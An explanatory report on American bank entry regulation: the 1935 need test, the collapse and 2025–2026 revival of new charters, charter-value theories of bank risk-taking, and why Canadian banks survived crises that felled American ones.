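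The DEA's opioid quotas also loosened as demand grew, because officials treated sales as a measure of need. At the NRC, the pressure to loosen rules came through Congress and the president. A safety rule is therefore likely to face the strongest opposition when companies most want to build, which is also when a mistake in the rule would affect the most new plants. By contrast, the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island in 1979, when utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors and few buyers were left to object.

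## Need tests and discretion: who may open a bank

A utility that wanted a reactor had to convince the NRC that the plant would be safe. From 1935, the founders of an American bank might also have to convince federal officials that their town needed another bank. Congress never said how many banks a town should have, so the answer depended largely on which officials were deciding.

### Free banking

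In the early nineteenth century, founders generally needed a special act of their state's legislature to open a bank. According to Sylla (1969), politicians took bribes or favours from people who wanted to open banks, and from established banks that wanted to stop them. Free-banking laws, such as New York's of 1838, replaced the legislature's decision with an entry standard applied by administrators. Banking was "free" in the sense that anyone who met the conditions could open a bank, but it was still regulated. A bank that issued notes, the paper money of the time, had to deposit bonds with the state as security for them.

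Bodenhorn (2004), in *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York*, found that New York's free banking law raised the rate at which new banks opened, compared with other states, but that the capital invested in banking did not grow significantly. Bodenhorn attributes the lack of growth mainly to the law's bond requirement, which made banking less profitable.

### The need test of 1935

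About 40 percent of American banks failed in the four years after the 1929 stock market crash (Klausner, 1991, *An Economic Analysis of Bank Regulatory Reform*). Congress responded by insuring deposits and protecting the surviving banks from competition. The *Banking Act of 1935* listed six factors for officials to consider before a new bank could have deposit insurance. Two of them, the community's "convenience and needs" and the bank's future earnings prospects, could serve as a need test. The Comptroller of the Currency judged national banks, the Federal Reserve judged state banks that joined its system, and the FDIC judged the rest.

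Banks that already belonged to the Federal Reserve System or to a temporary insurance fund became insured "without application or approval", so they did not have to show, as new banks did, that their towns needed them.

Officials had considered need before the act. *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, a guide from that earlier period, told founders that an examiner would visit the town and consider whether it needed more banking facilities. But if the Comptroller refused them, founders could then try for a state charter. After 1935 a state bank also needed federal consent to get deposit insurance, and without insurance it would have struggled to attract depositors if its neighbours were insured.

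Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, compared the rate at which banks opened before the act with the rate from 1936 to 1962. After adjusting for changes in the industry's profits, he concluded that the new regime had cut entry by at least half. The unadjusted rate fell from about 170 openings a year for every 10,000 existing banks in 1921–1935 to about 70 in 1936–1962. The earlier figure leaves out 1933 and 1934, when an unusual number of suspended banks reopened.

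Peltzman's adjustment for profits probably exaggerated the effect of the restriction. High profits normally attract new firms, so his method predicted a lot of entry after 1935, partly because the restriction itself had raised banks' profits by keeping competitors out. He then attributed the shortfall in new banks to the restriction. Linda and Franklin Edwards, who reanalysed his data in 1974, agreed that he had overstated the effect but still thought it substantial. In any comparison of these two periods, it is also hard to separate the effect of the act from that of the Depression and the Second World War, which would have discouraged founders anyway.

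Entry later recovered, although the need test stayed in force. James Saxon, who became Comptroller in November 1961, was much more willing than his predecessors to grant charters. The rate of openings rose, fell back by 1966, his last year, and climbed again from 1968. From 1962 to 1983 it averaged about the same as before 1935. Saxon's policy doesn't explain the whole recovery, since the rate had arguably been rising since the 1950s. But the recovery shows that the strictness of the need test depended on the officials applying it.

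### Thousands of local markets

The United States restricted entry but still had about 27,000 banks before the failures of the early 1930s, according to Klausner. Many thousands survived those failures. The need test did little to reduce the national total because officials applied it one community at a time. Other laws kept banks from expanding into each other's communities. State laws had restricted branches since the nineteenth century, and federal laws restricted branching by national banks and the purchase of banks in other states.

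A country can have thousands of banks and little competition. Suppose it has 1,000 towns, officials allow three banks in each, and no bank may open a branch elsewhere. The country has 3,000 banks, but each customer can choose among only three. If the government instead allowed 20 banks, each with branches in half the towns, the average town would have ten.

The restrictions on branches suited small banks with a single office. White (1982), in *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation*, found that these banks formed the most effective political coalition in the decades before the Depression, and that their influence largely explains why some banking laws lasted. The banks had thousands of owners across the country, so an industry can evidently defend a barrier to entry without being concentrated. The restrictions also left many banks dependent on one town's economy, which made them more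 vulnerable in a crisis.

### Banks' competitors without charters

The law also limited competition for deposits. Banks could not pay interest on checking accounts, and the Federal Reserve set a ceiling on the rates they paid on savings. If anyone had been free to open a bank, new banks would have competed away the extra profit by offering more branches and better service. Because entry was restricted, existing banks could keep some of that profit as rent.

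Money-market funds got round both the charter and the ceiling. They sell shares to savers and invest the money in safe short-term debt, such as Treasury bills. Savers can withdraw their money quickly, and many funds let them write cheques. Because savers legally buy shares rather than make deposits, the funds need no bank charter, but they also have no deposit insurance.

If the ceiling is 5 percent and Treasury bills pay 12 percent, a saver with $10,000 earns $500 a year at a bank. A fund that keeps half a percentage point for its costs can pay $1,150. The ceiling makes little difference when market rates are low, but when they rise it drives savers away from the banks it was meant to protect.

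According to Klausner, computers and telecommunications helped mutual funds, securities firms and even industrial companies compete with banks for savers and borrowers. By 1980 the rules that had kept competitors out were confining banks to a shrinking market, because banks could not offer the new products their customers were moving to. The charter still gave banks the exclusive right to take insured deposits, but that right was worth less once savers had a close substitute.

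*Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* calls such workarounds "market adaptation" and notes that the industry eventually stopped supporting the interest-rate restrictions. Beginning in 1980, Congress phased out the ceilings on all accounts except checking accounts.

The barriers between local markets also came down. In the 1980s groups of states agreed to admit each other's banks, and in 1994 Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which let banks run branches across state lines. A branch of an out-of-state bank gives a town's customers another choice without adding a charter, so from then on the number of banks could fall while competition in a given town increased.

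### Charters since 1990

The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) counts applications and approvals for new national banks. The table adds up its annual figures.

| Period | Applications | Approvals | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 813 | 695 | 70 |
| 2000–07 | 381 | 302 | 38 |
| 2008–10 | 79 | 50 | 17 |
| 2011–19 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 2020–24 | 33 | 15 | 3 |
| 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 40 | 21 | 13 |

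The OCC approved 101 new banks in 1997 and 116 in 1998, the most in any year since 1990. It approved none in 2012, 2014, 2015 or 2024, but had approved 14 in 2026 by 5 August. These figures exclude state-chartered banks, but new ones became rare too. The United States lost more than 800 independent commercial banks, 14 percent of the total, between 2007 and 2013. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) attributes most of this decline to the collapse in new bank openings rather than to failures.

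So few people applied for national charters that formal refusals can't explain the collapse. From 2011 to 2019 the OCC received 15 applications and approved ten. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller, blames regulators for discouraging founders from applying, according to the OCC. Preparing an application is expensive, so people who expect a refusal won't apply. But the figures would look the same if founders had stayed away because they saw no profit in banking.

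Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate these explanations. The Federal Reserve economists used data from 1976 to 2013 to model whether a new bank would open in a given county in a given year, based on interest rates, local conditions such as income and population, and the regulatory regime. They predicted how many banks would have opened after the financial crisis if regulation had not changed, and found that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened anyway, mainly because the economy was weak and interest rates were low.

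Low rates hurt new banks most because they have no older loans still earning higher interest, and they keep more of their money in short-term assets. New banks' interest margins had a correlation of 0.92 with the Federal Reserve's main rate, compared with 0.27 for large established banks. Existing banks also nearly stopped expanding into new areas after the crisis. Rules that applied only to new banks could not have caused that. One such rule, from 2009, made new banks keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

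Regulation could account for more than 25 percent of the decline despite the 75 percent figure, because low interest rates and regulation could have deterred the same people. Suppose 100 groups want to open banks. Low rates would deter 75 of them and hostile regulators would deter 60, including 50 of those 75, so together they would deter 85. Low rates alone would still deter 75, which is 88 percent of the decline, and the regulators alone would deter 60. Adams and Gramlich acknowledge that the separate effect of regulation is hard to measure, because the new rules arrived at the same time as the low rates.

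Few new banks opened after the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by July 2023, even though small banks' income increased. This suggests that low rates had not been the main obstacle. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006, and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. They attribute the decline mainly to technology. Large banks can spread the cost of computer systems over more customers and serve distant towns online, which leaves less room for new local banks. They also found that more regulation was associated with fewer new banks.

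Their evidence for technology is not very strong. They had only 64 annual observations, and they measured technology by total private investment in it, which has risen for decades. Anything else that rose steadily over those years could produce a similar result. They also measured regulation crudely, by counting pages of federal rules for the whole economy.

### The rise of 2025 and 2026

Applications to the OCC rose from one in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and to 22 in just over seven months of 2026. The administration changed during this period, while technology and population changed far more slowly, which supports Gould's view that officials had been discouraging founders. Gould called 2025 a "return to the norm" when the year's count stood at 14 (Banking Dive, 2025), but the OCC averaged 81 applications a year in the 1990s.

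Many of the newcomers will not be banks in the usual sense. Companies dealing in cryptocurrencies and other digital assets led the rise, and most of them wanted national trust charters. A trust bank manages or safeguards other people's assets but cannot take deposits or make ordinary loans. It has no deposits to insure, so it does not need the FDIC's consent and avoids the FDIC's version of the need test. Demand for these charters probably also rose because Congress passed a law in July 2025 that gave issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, a new reason to seek federal approval.

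On 12 December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five trust charters, including those of the stablecoin issuers Circle and Paxos. Circle received final approval in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026). The law firm also lists five full-service banks that received conditional approval in 2026. One of them, Augustus National Bank, applied in December 2025 and had the consent of the OCC and the FDIC by early August. The FDIC still had to consider the convenience and needs of the community, as the 1935 act had required, but this did not delay the application for long.

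Established banks objected through the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, which argued that the OCC had no legal authority to extend trust charters in this way. ICBA (2025) also complained that the newcomers wanted the benefits of a bank charter without the full set of bank regulations. When the OCC adopted a rule on trust charters in February 2026, ICBA (2026) objected that the agency would use it to charter trust banks with substantial non-fiduciary business, meaning services with no duty to manage assets on a client's behalf.

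Gould replies that trust banks have provided such services for decades. In the third quarter of 2025 they held nearly $2 trillion of assets through these services. This weakens the claim that the business is new to trust banks. But those assets were only about a quarter of what they administered, so the figure does not show that a trust bank is allowed to do little else, which is closer to what ICBA disputes. Small banks have a commercial reason to complain, since they could lose deposits to stablecoins, but their legal argument may still be right.

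In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) conditionally approved a trust charter for World Liberty Financial, a company co-founded by members of President Trump's family (Lucy, 2026, *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter*). The OCC had already approved several companies without such connections, so the decision does not prove favouritism. But the president appoints the Comptroller, who has a good deal of discretion, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have succeeded without its connections. This would have been easier to check under a free-banking law, which left officials less to decide.

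ICBA sued the OCC on 2 October (Williams 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The case threatens 21 trust charters, and *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge* (Sanneh 2026) explains why the banks have a better chance than they once would have. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The doctrine was in force when courts let the DEA admit one drug maker and refuse another, but the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Even if the OCC wins, a later Comptroller could go back to discouraging applicants without any change in the law.

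## Charter value: whether protection from entry makes banks careful

Congress restricted bank entry in 1935, hoping to prevent failures. Economists later explained more exactly why this might work, using the idea of *charter value*, the present value of the future profits a bank loses if it fails and the government withdraws its charter.

One argument holds that limits on entry make banks more careful, though researchers have since challenged nearly every step of it. The limits raise a bank's profits because its customers have fewer alternatives. If the bank fails, its owners lose the charter and its future profits, so they have a reason to turn down gambles that the owners of a less profitable bank would accept. By the same reasoning, when officials let in more competitors, profits fall, charters lose value and banks take more risk.

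### When a bank gambles

A bank's owners cannot lose more than they have put in, so they may want more risk than is good for everyone else. Suppose a bank can make safe loans, which earn its owners $5 million this year, or risky ones, which have a 90 percent chance of earning them $8 million. If the risky loans go bad, the bank fails, the owners get nothing, and the bank is $40 million short of what it owes its depositors. The risky loans earn the owners $7.2 million on average, more than the safe ones. But the shortfall, which someone else has to bear, averages $4 million, so the risky loans are worth only $3.2 million overall.

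If depositors stood to lose that money and knew what the bank was doing, they would demand enough extra interest to make up for it. The gamble would then be worth only $3.2 million to the owners, who would choose the safe loans. Insured depositors have no reason to demand extra interest, since they get their money back either way. If the insurer charges every bank the same premium, the owners keep the gain from the gamble and the insurer bears the loss.

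Charter value gives the owners a reason of their own to be careful. Let *s* be the profit from the safe loans, *g* the profit from the gamble if it succeeds, *p* the probability that it succeeds, and *C* the charter value. A safe bank is worth *s* + *C* to its owners. A bank that gambles is worth *p*(*g* + *C*), because the owners keep this year's profit and the charter only if the gamble succeeds. They therefore play safe if

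*s* + *C* ≥ *p*(*g* + *C*), which is the same as *C* ≥ (*pg* − *s*)/(1 − *p*).

In the example, *s* is 5, *g* is 8 and *p* is 0.9, so the threshold is (7.2 − 5)/0.1, or $22 million. If the charter is worth $30 million, the owners end up with $35 million if they play safe and an average of $34.2 million if they gamble, so they play safe. If it is worth $15 million, they end up with $20 million if they play safe and an average of $20.7 million if they gamble, so they gamble.

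Competition lowers the charter value and raises the threshold. Suppose new rivals force the bank to pay its depositors $2 million more a year. The safe loans now earn $3 million and a successful gamble $6 million. The threshold rises to $24 million because the owners don't pay the extra interest if the bank fails. Losing $2 million a year for ever, discounted at 10 percent, takes $20 million off the charter value. A charter that was worth $30 million is now worth $10 million, far below the threshold.

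A bank's risk-taking can rise suddenly as its charter loses value. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) models a bank that stays safe until the value of its charter falls below a threshold, then takes as much risk as regulators allow. Competition could therefore increase for years without visible harm before many banks began taking large risks at about the same time.

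### Keeley's study of large banks

American bank failures rose from an average of about six a year between the Second World War and 1981 to 120 in 1985, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Recent Bank Failures* (1986). Deposit insurance alone could not explain why failures rose when they did, because it dated from the 1930s.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had lowered charter values, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital (the owners' own money in the bank). His data covered 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value with Tobin's *q*, the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts. If the accounts show assets of $100 million and investors value them at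 $103 million, the investors presumably expect the bank to earn more than a normal return.

Keeley found that banking companies with higher market-to-book ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors thought them safer. These results support the premise that owners with more to lose take fewer risks. They are weaker evidence that limiting entry makes banks careful, because good management can also raise a bank's ratio.

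*Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) explains other faults in the ratio. A bank's share price also includes the value of its deposit insurance guarantee, which is worth most to the owners of a risky bank. Suppose one bank's share price reflects $4 million of protected profits and a guarantee worth $1 million, and another's reflects $1 million of profits and a guarantee worth $4 million. If their assets are the same, so are their ratios, but only the first bank has much to lose. This error would tend to hide the relationship Keeley was looking for, so it doesn't undermine his finding. Another fault could create the relationship where none exists, because a bank whose loans have gone bad looks risky and has a low share price even if its owners didn't mean to take risks when they made the loans.

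Interest rates had changed as well as competition. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989) names their steep rise from late 1979 through 1981 as the catalyst for the crisis among thrifts, the savings institutions that specialised in home loans. The profits of small banks also fit Keeley's account poorly. According to the FDIC (2024), returns at banks with less than $100 million in assets, the great majority of banks, rose in the late 1970s to about 1.1 percent of assets in 1980. If competition was reducing the value of these banks' charters, it had not yet reduced their current profits. Large banks, which Keeley studied, faced a greater threat because they were losing big corporate borrowers to other sources of finance.

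### Texas thrifts and later tests

Other researchers who looked for a link between charter value and risk got inconsistent results. By Gan's account, one study's results matched Keeley's, two studies had results that depended on the years they examined, and another found that banks with plenty of capital did not behave as the theory predicts.

Gan tried to get round these problems by studying thrifts in Texas during a property slump. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and a new federal law cut the tax advantages of owning property, neither of which the thrifts had caused. House prices in Houston fell by more than 30 percent between 1984 and 1987, and the slump wiped out the thrifts' current profits. In theory, thrifts with good prospects should then have become as safe as possible in order to survive, while those with poor prospects should have gambled on a recovery.

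The sample was 259 thrifts, 187 of them in urban areas. Hardly any had publicly traded shares, so Gan used their profits in 1984, before the slump, to represent charter value. The number of thrifts in each town helped to predict those profits. Gan measured risk by the thrifts' direct investment in property and their use of *brokered deposits*, which brokers collect from savers around the country and place in large bundles, often with whichever institution pays the most interest.

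| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, urban Texas thrifts | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Direct property investment, rural Texas thrifts | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Direct property investment, thrifts in other states | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Brokered deposits, urban Texas thrifts | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| Brokered deposits, rural Texas thrifts | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Brokered deposits, thrifts in other states | 1.4% | 1.1% |

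The property investments look small, but a thrift often put a nominal sum into a development and then lent the developer much more.

Urban thrifts with more local competitors earned less. Gan's estimates imply that a thrift with one rival in town had a return about 0.7 percentage points lower than a thrift with none, and that the lower return made it roughly 20 percentage points more likely to increase its property investments. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The results for brokered deposits are similar but weaker. Gan found no effect in rural areas, probably because the slump hardly reached them.

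The study is stronger than Keeley's on one point, because it connects the number of local competitors to profits and then to risk. But the number of competitors explained only a small part of the differences in profit. Gan also found no significant relationship between charter value and the general level of risk across the whole period from 1984 to 1989; it appeared only when the slump came. Charter value did not predict which thrifts failed, perhaps because regulators left many insolvent ones open.

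Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005) examined American banks from 1986 to 2003. Banks with high charter values were less risky in the earlier years, when the average charter was worth little. The relationship later weakened, although charters had become much more valuable. Furlong and Kwan attribute the weakening to larger capital cushions and closer scrutiny by investors. The threshold would also produce this pattern, because a more valuable charter does not make a bank more careful once the bank is safely above it.

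Their study also casts doubt on the idea that more competition lowers charter values. The average value rose while Congress was letting banks into each other's states, and a bank's size and efficiency contributed most to the value of its charter. They cite Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), who found that banks' loan losses fell after states allowed branching, apparently because better-run banks took business from worse-run ones. If entry replaces bad lenders with good ones, it can make the system safer even while it reduces existing banks' profits.

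A 2022 study by the economists Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck supports the charter value argument. It used a nineteenth-century rule that required founders of a national bank to raise twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. The economists compared towns near that limit to isolate the effect of a barrier to entry. Banks in the towns that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. There was no federal deposit insurance at the time, so competition may encourage banks to gamble even when depositors can lose money. This is the most direct test of the effect of entry, though it covers only small local lenders.

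The study also found that banks in the protected towns lent less. Whether protection is worth that loss depends on how much harm it prevents. *Why Financial Crises Recur* (Gorton and Zhang, 2025) cites an estimate that the crisis of 2007–08 cost the United States as much as $30 trillion. On that figure, reducing the chance of such a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point a year would be worth $30 billion a year. A policy could therefore cost bank customers a lot of money and still be worthwhile, but only if it reduced the risk.

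### Capital as a substitute

Regulators can also make owners careful by requiring more capital, because the owners lose it if the bank fails. In the example, $1 million of capital deters a gamble as well as $1 million of charter value does. A bank whose charter is worth $15 million would need $7 million of capital to reach the $22 million threshold.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, argue that capital requirements can also weaken a bank's incentive to be careful. Capital is expensive, so requiring owners to hold more of it lowers the bank's future profits and therefore its charter value. Suppose the owners' money earns three percentage points less inside the bank than elsewhere, and they discount future profits at 10 percent. Holding $10 million of capital then costs them $300,000 a year, which reduces the charter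 value by $3 million. If the charter value starts at $15 million, and the bank is careful only when charter value and capital total at least $22 million, it needs the full $10 million of capital (15 − 3 + 10 = 22). If the gap in earnings were more than ten percentage points, each extra dollar of capital would reduce the charter value by more than a dollar and make gambling more attractive. In their model this happens when owners are patient, because patient owners care most about future profits.

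Banks also compete for deposits. For a bank at the threshold, the extra profit from gambling this year only just makes up for the risk of losing its charter. If the bank offers slightly higher interest than its rivals, it attracts some of their deposits and can gamble with those too, which makes gambling worth the risk. The regulator must therefore require more capital than the threshold implies. Hellmann and his co-authors conclude that capital rules can prevent gambling, but that a lower capital requirement combined with a ceiling on deposit interest would do so at less cost.

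Hellmann and colleagues prefer ceilings on deposit rates to limits on entry. Fewer competitors would raise charter values, but each bank could still bid for its rivals' deposits. They acknowledge that ceilings have practical problems too. American banks under the old ceilings competed by giving away toasters and opening branches, which used up some of the profit that was supposed to keep them careful, and savers could turn to money-market funds.

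A licence fee could keep charters valuable without a cap on the number of banks. Founders will open a bank only if they expect the charter to be worth at least what it costs to set the bank up. If that cost is $10 million, new banks can keep entering until charters are worth only $10 million, which in this example is too little to keep any bank from gambling. If the government adds a fee of $12 million, entry stops when charters are worth $22 million. Anyone who pays the fee may enter, and the government collects the rent. But officials would have to know how valuable a charter must be to keep banks from gambling before they could set the fee.

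Another option is to charge banks for the risks they take. In the example, a premium of $4 million for making the risky loans would reduce the gamble's value to $3.2 million, and no charter value would be needed to deter it. Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, found that premiums based on risk lead to fewer failures in their model than having no insurance. But the insurer has to be able to see the risk, and a bank that wants to gamble has reason to hide it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance*, criticized Congress for relaxing the rules on banks in the 1980s without reforming their insurance, which left them freer to compete and also riskier.

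### Risk chosen by borrowers

The charter value argument assumes that the bank decides how much risk to take, whereas *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) assumes that the bank's borrowers do. A bank protected from entry can charge borrowers higher interest rates, which encourage them to take more risk.

Suppose a firm borrows $100,000. It can choose a safe project that earns $20,000 before interest, or a risky one that earns $30,000 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise loses everything, so that the firm defaults. If the bank charges 4 percent interest, the safe project leaves the firm $16,000 and the risky one an average of $15,600, so the firm chooses the safe project. If the bank charges 10 percent, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000, and the firm chooses the risky one. A bank with no competitors can charge the higher rate, which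 makes its loans riskier even if its owners are careful and its charter is valuable.

A follow-up, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, compared this theory with the charter value theory. It used data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993. Banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, as Boyd and de Nicoló had predicted. But concentration is a poor measure of limits on entry, since a market can also become concentrated because one efficient bank outcompeted the rest.

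Boyd and de Nicoló's model also has a weakness, which Martinez-Miera and Repullo identified in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (working paper 2008, revised version published 2010). In the original model, either all loans default together or none do. In reality, some borrowers default while others pay, and the interest from those who pay helps cover the losses. Competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers safer but also leaves banks with less interest to cover losses.

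The table applies the formulas and main set of assumptions from Martinez-Miera and Repullo's paper to four interest margins. The margin is the difference between what the bank charges borrowers and what it pays depositors.

| Interest margin | Expected share of loans that default | Share of defaults that would ruin the bank | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 53% | 5.8% |
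| 20% | 11% | 31% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3% | 12.5% |

Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose the numbers to show how the risk of bank failure changes with the number of banks, so the margins and failure rates are not realistic. As competition pushes the margin down from 50 percent to 20 percent, the bank becomes less likely to fail, because the benefit of safer borrowers outweighs the loss of some of its cushion. Below 20 percent, the loss of cushion matters more and failure becomes more likely. The risk therefore follows a U shape as the number of banks grows, and is lowest with three banks in this example.

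The safest number of banks depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how much higher interest rates raise borrowers' risk of default and how closely their defaults are linked. In the table, each additional percentage point of interest raises the chance of default by half a point. If borrowers hardly respond to interest rates, or if their defaults have little to do with one another, a single bank is safest. If nearly all of them default at once, the safest number can exceed 100. Adding charter value to the model makes banks safer in general but does not change which number is safest. So a regulator who wanted to limit entry for safety would need to know both of these facts about borrowers, which probably vary between markets and over time.

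### Whether failure costs the owners their charter

A valuable charter deters gambling only if the owners expect to lose it if the bank fails. If regulators let the owners of a failed bank keep the charter half the time, the charter value needed to deter gambling in the example doubles to $44 million, and a bank whose charter is worth $30 million now gambles.

Regulators gave thrift owners good reason to expect leniency in the 1980s. Closing an insolvent thrift meant repaying its depositors, and the government fund that insured them could not afford to. By 1989 the fund was insolvent by about $90 billion, according to Treasury estimates reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Under a plan that began in 1988, regulators merged failing Texas thrifts with healthier ones and, according to Gan, often credited the merged firms with capital that existed only on paper. The owners of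 an insolvent thrift that stays open have little left to lose by gambling, because a win can make the thrift solvent again while further losses fall on the insurer.

Congress then made it harder for regulators to delay action against failing institutions. A 1989 law strengthened their powers to close insolvent thrifts promptly, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (1989) explains. A 1991 law required regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls and introduced deposit insurance premiums based on risk. Both laws made taking large risks less attractive without restricting entry into banking.

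Limits on entry can make the threat of closure less believable. A government can close one of 3,000 small banks without much disruption, but if it has licensed only three, closing one could cut off a third of the country's credit. The government could still deter the owners from taking risks by wiping out their shares when it rescues the bank. If it lets them keep the bank, the limit on entry makes their charter more valuable but also makes them less likely to lose it.

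## Few banks or many: Canada and the United States in the 1930s and 2008

Economic models differ on whether a country is safer with few banks or many, so people often look to Canada and the United States for evidence. For most of the last century Canada has had a handful of large banks with branches across the country, all under one federal law. The United States had thousands of small banks, many with a single office. *Bank Capital and Implicit Government Support* (Wagster 2008) counts 11 Canadian banks in 1929 and more than 25,000 American ones. The two economies then shrank by similar amounts, but only American banks failed.

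| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in 1929 | 11 | More than 25,000 |
| Bank failures, 1930–33 | 0 | About 9,000 |
| Banks in 2008 | About 20 domestic banks | About 8,300 insured banks and savings institutions |
| Bank failures, 2008–12 | 0 | 465 |

### How Canada came to have so few banks

Canada set no limit on the number of banks. Founders needed a charter, and then had to raise capital to get a certificate to start business. Carr, Mathewson and Quigley (1995), in *Stability in the Absence of Deposit Insurance*, found that Canada issued 25 new charters between 1900 and 1929 but only 11 certificates. Three independent Canadian groups obtained charters between 1930 and 1966, but none raised the money to open. Carr and colleagues suggest that the market had room for only a few banks of efficient size. Mergers reduced the number further. Between 1890 and 1966, 12 banks failed,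 while 37 merged or sold themselves to rivals.

Canadian banking therefore became concentrated more through mergers and economies of scale than through licensing, which makes it an imperfect precedent for limiting entry.

In *Fragile by Design* (2014), the economist Charles Calomiris and the political scientist Stephen Haber trace the difference between the two countries' banking systems to politics. Canada's constitution of 1867 gave the national parliament authority over banking, and local interests found it hard to block nationwide branching there. American states chartered their own banks, and small bankers defended limits on branches with the support of farmers. This account explains why the two systems differed for so long, but not which of the differences made Canadian banks safer.

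### Branches that spread risk

One possible explanation is the branch network. Suppose a country has ten regions, each with a 10 percent chance of a slump in any year, and a slump costs a bank 12 percent of its loans in that region. A bank whose capital equals 8 percent of its loans fails in one year out of ten if it lends in a single region. If it lends equally in all ten, each slump costs it only 1.2 percent of its total loans, so it fails only if at least seven regions slump in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 110,000 if the slumps are independent. But if all the regions slump at once, spreading loans across them doesn't make the bank any safer.

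The last Canadian merger of the period, the Imperial Bank's purchase of the Weyburn Security Bank in 1931, fits this account. Weyburn had 30 branches, all in southern Saskatchewan. After poor harvests in 1929 and 1930, its customers began moving their deposits to larger banks. A government inspector judged the bank solvent but urged its manager to sell. The American banks that failed in the 1920s were also mostly small and rural, and depended on local farmers.

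Wagster tested whether diversification protected Canada's banks by comparing the four largest with four smaller ones. If it did, the large banks should have suffered less, but their shares lost somewhat more after the stock market crash of 1929 and about as much when Britain left the gold standard in 1931. All eight banks had branch networks, so the test shows little about how banks with branches compare with single-office banks.

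Mark Carlson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2004 that American banks with branches were less likely to survive the Depression than banks without them. He suggested that the banks with branches had made riskier investments because diversification gave them some protection. Branches can protect a bank from a local crop failure, but they help much less in a national depression.

### Were Canadian banks solvent in the 1930s?

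Canadian banks may have survived because depositors expected the government to rescue them. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993), in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922-1940*, restated the banks' accounts at market values and concluded that only one surviving bank was solvent during the Depression. A bank with $100 million of loans on its books and $92 million of deposits looks sound, but it could not repay all its depositors if the loans would sell for only $88 million. Kryzanowski and Roberts argued that the government kept such banks open by implicitly guaranteeing all deposits, lending to banks and encouraging weak ones to merge with stronger ones. National branches mattered mainly because they made this policy easier to carry out.

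Carr and colleagues replied that the government had never behaved as though it guaranteed deposits. Six of the 12 bank failures since 1890 had cost depositors money. When fraud brought down the Home Bank in 1923, its depositors recovered only 47 percent of their money, even after Parliament voted partial compensation.

Carr and colleagues also objected to how Kryzanowski and Roberts valued the banks' ordinary loans, which they had marked down in line with the fall in economic activity. A bank normally holds collateral worth more than the loan and can demand more if its value falls, so a borrower can go bankrupt without costing the bank anything. Kryzanowski and Roberts also took as a sign of leniency a 1931 regulation that allowed banks to report their securities at book value. Carr and colleagues say the banks never used it and that it lapsed after a few months.

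Their best evidence is a 1944 audit of the Bank of Nova Scotia, Canada's fourth-largest bank in 1930. From 1931 to 1935 the bank lost $15.95 million on loans and investments, equal to 47 percent of its published capital and reserves. It covered the losses from profits and unpublished reserves, and stayed solvent.

In *Perspectives on Canadian Bank Insolvency during the 1930s*, Kryzanowski and Roberts (1999) replied that none of this contradicted their argument. They pointed out that auditors and officials had interests of their own, and that accounts can value an asset at more than it would sell for elsewhere.

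Wagster takes a position between the two sides. Canadian banks had increased their capital by 30.5 percent between 1927 and 1930, which he thinks enabled them to survive the crash. He estimates that, of the years he studied, the large banks were insolvent at market values only in 1932 and 1933, and that the smaller banks' capital had fallen to about zero. In 1932 the eight banks' borrowing from the government equalled about 12 percent of their demand deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time.

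Carr and colleagues have shown that at least one large bank was solvent, but one audit doesn't show that the others were. The government let the Home Bank fail, but that bank held less than 1 percent of the public's deposits, and the government might still have rescued the Bank of Montreal in 1932. The government's loans are documented, while the guarantee is inferred from the banks' survival. If depositors did believe in a guarantee, the small number of banks probably helped, since a promise to back ten banks is easier to believe than a promise to back 25,000.

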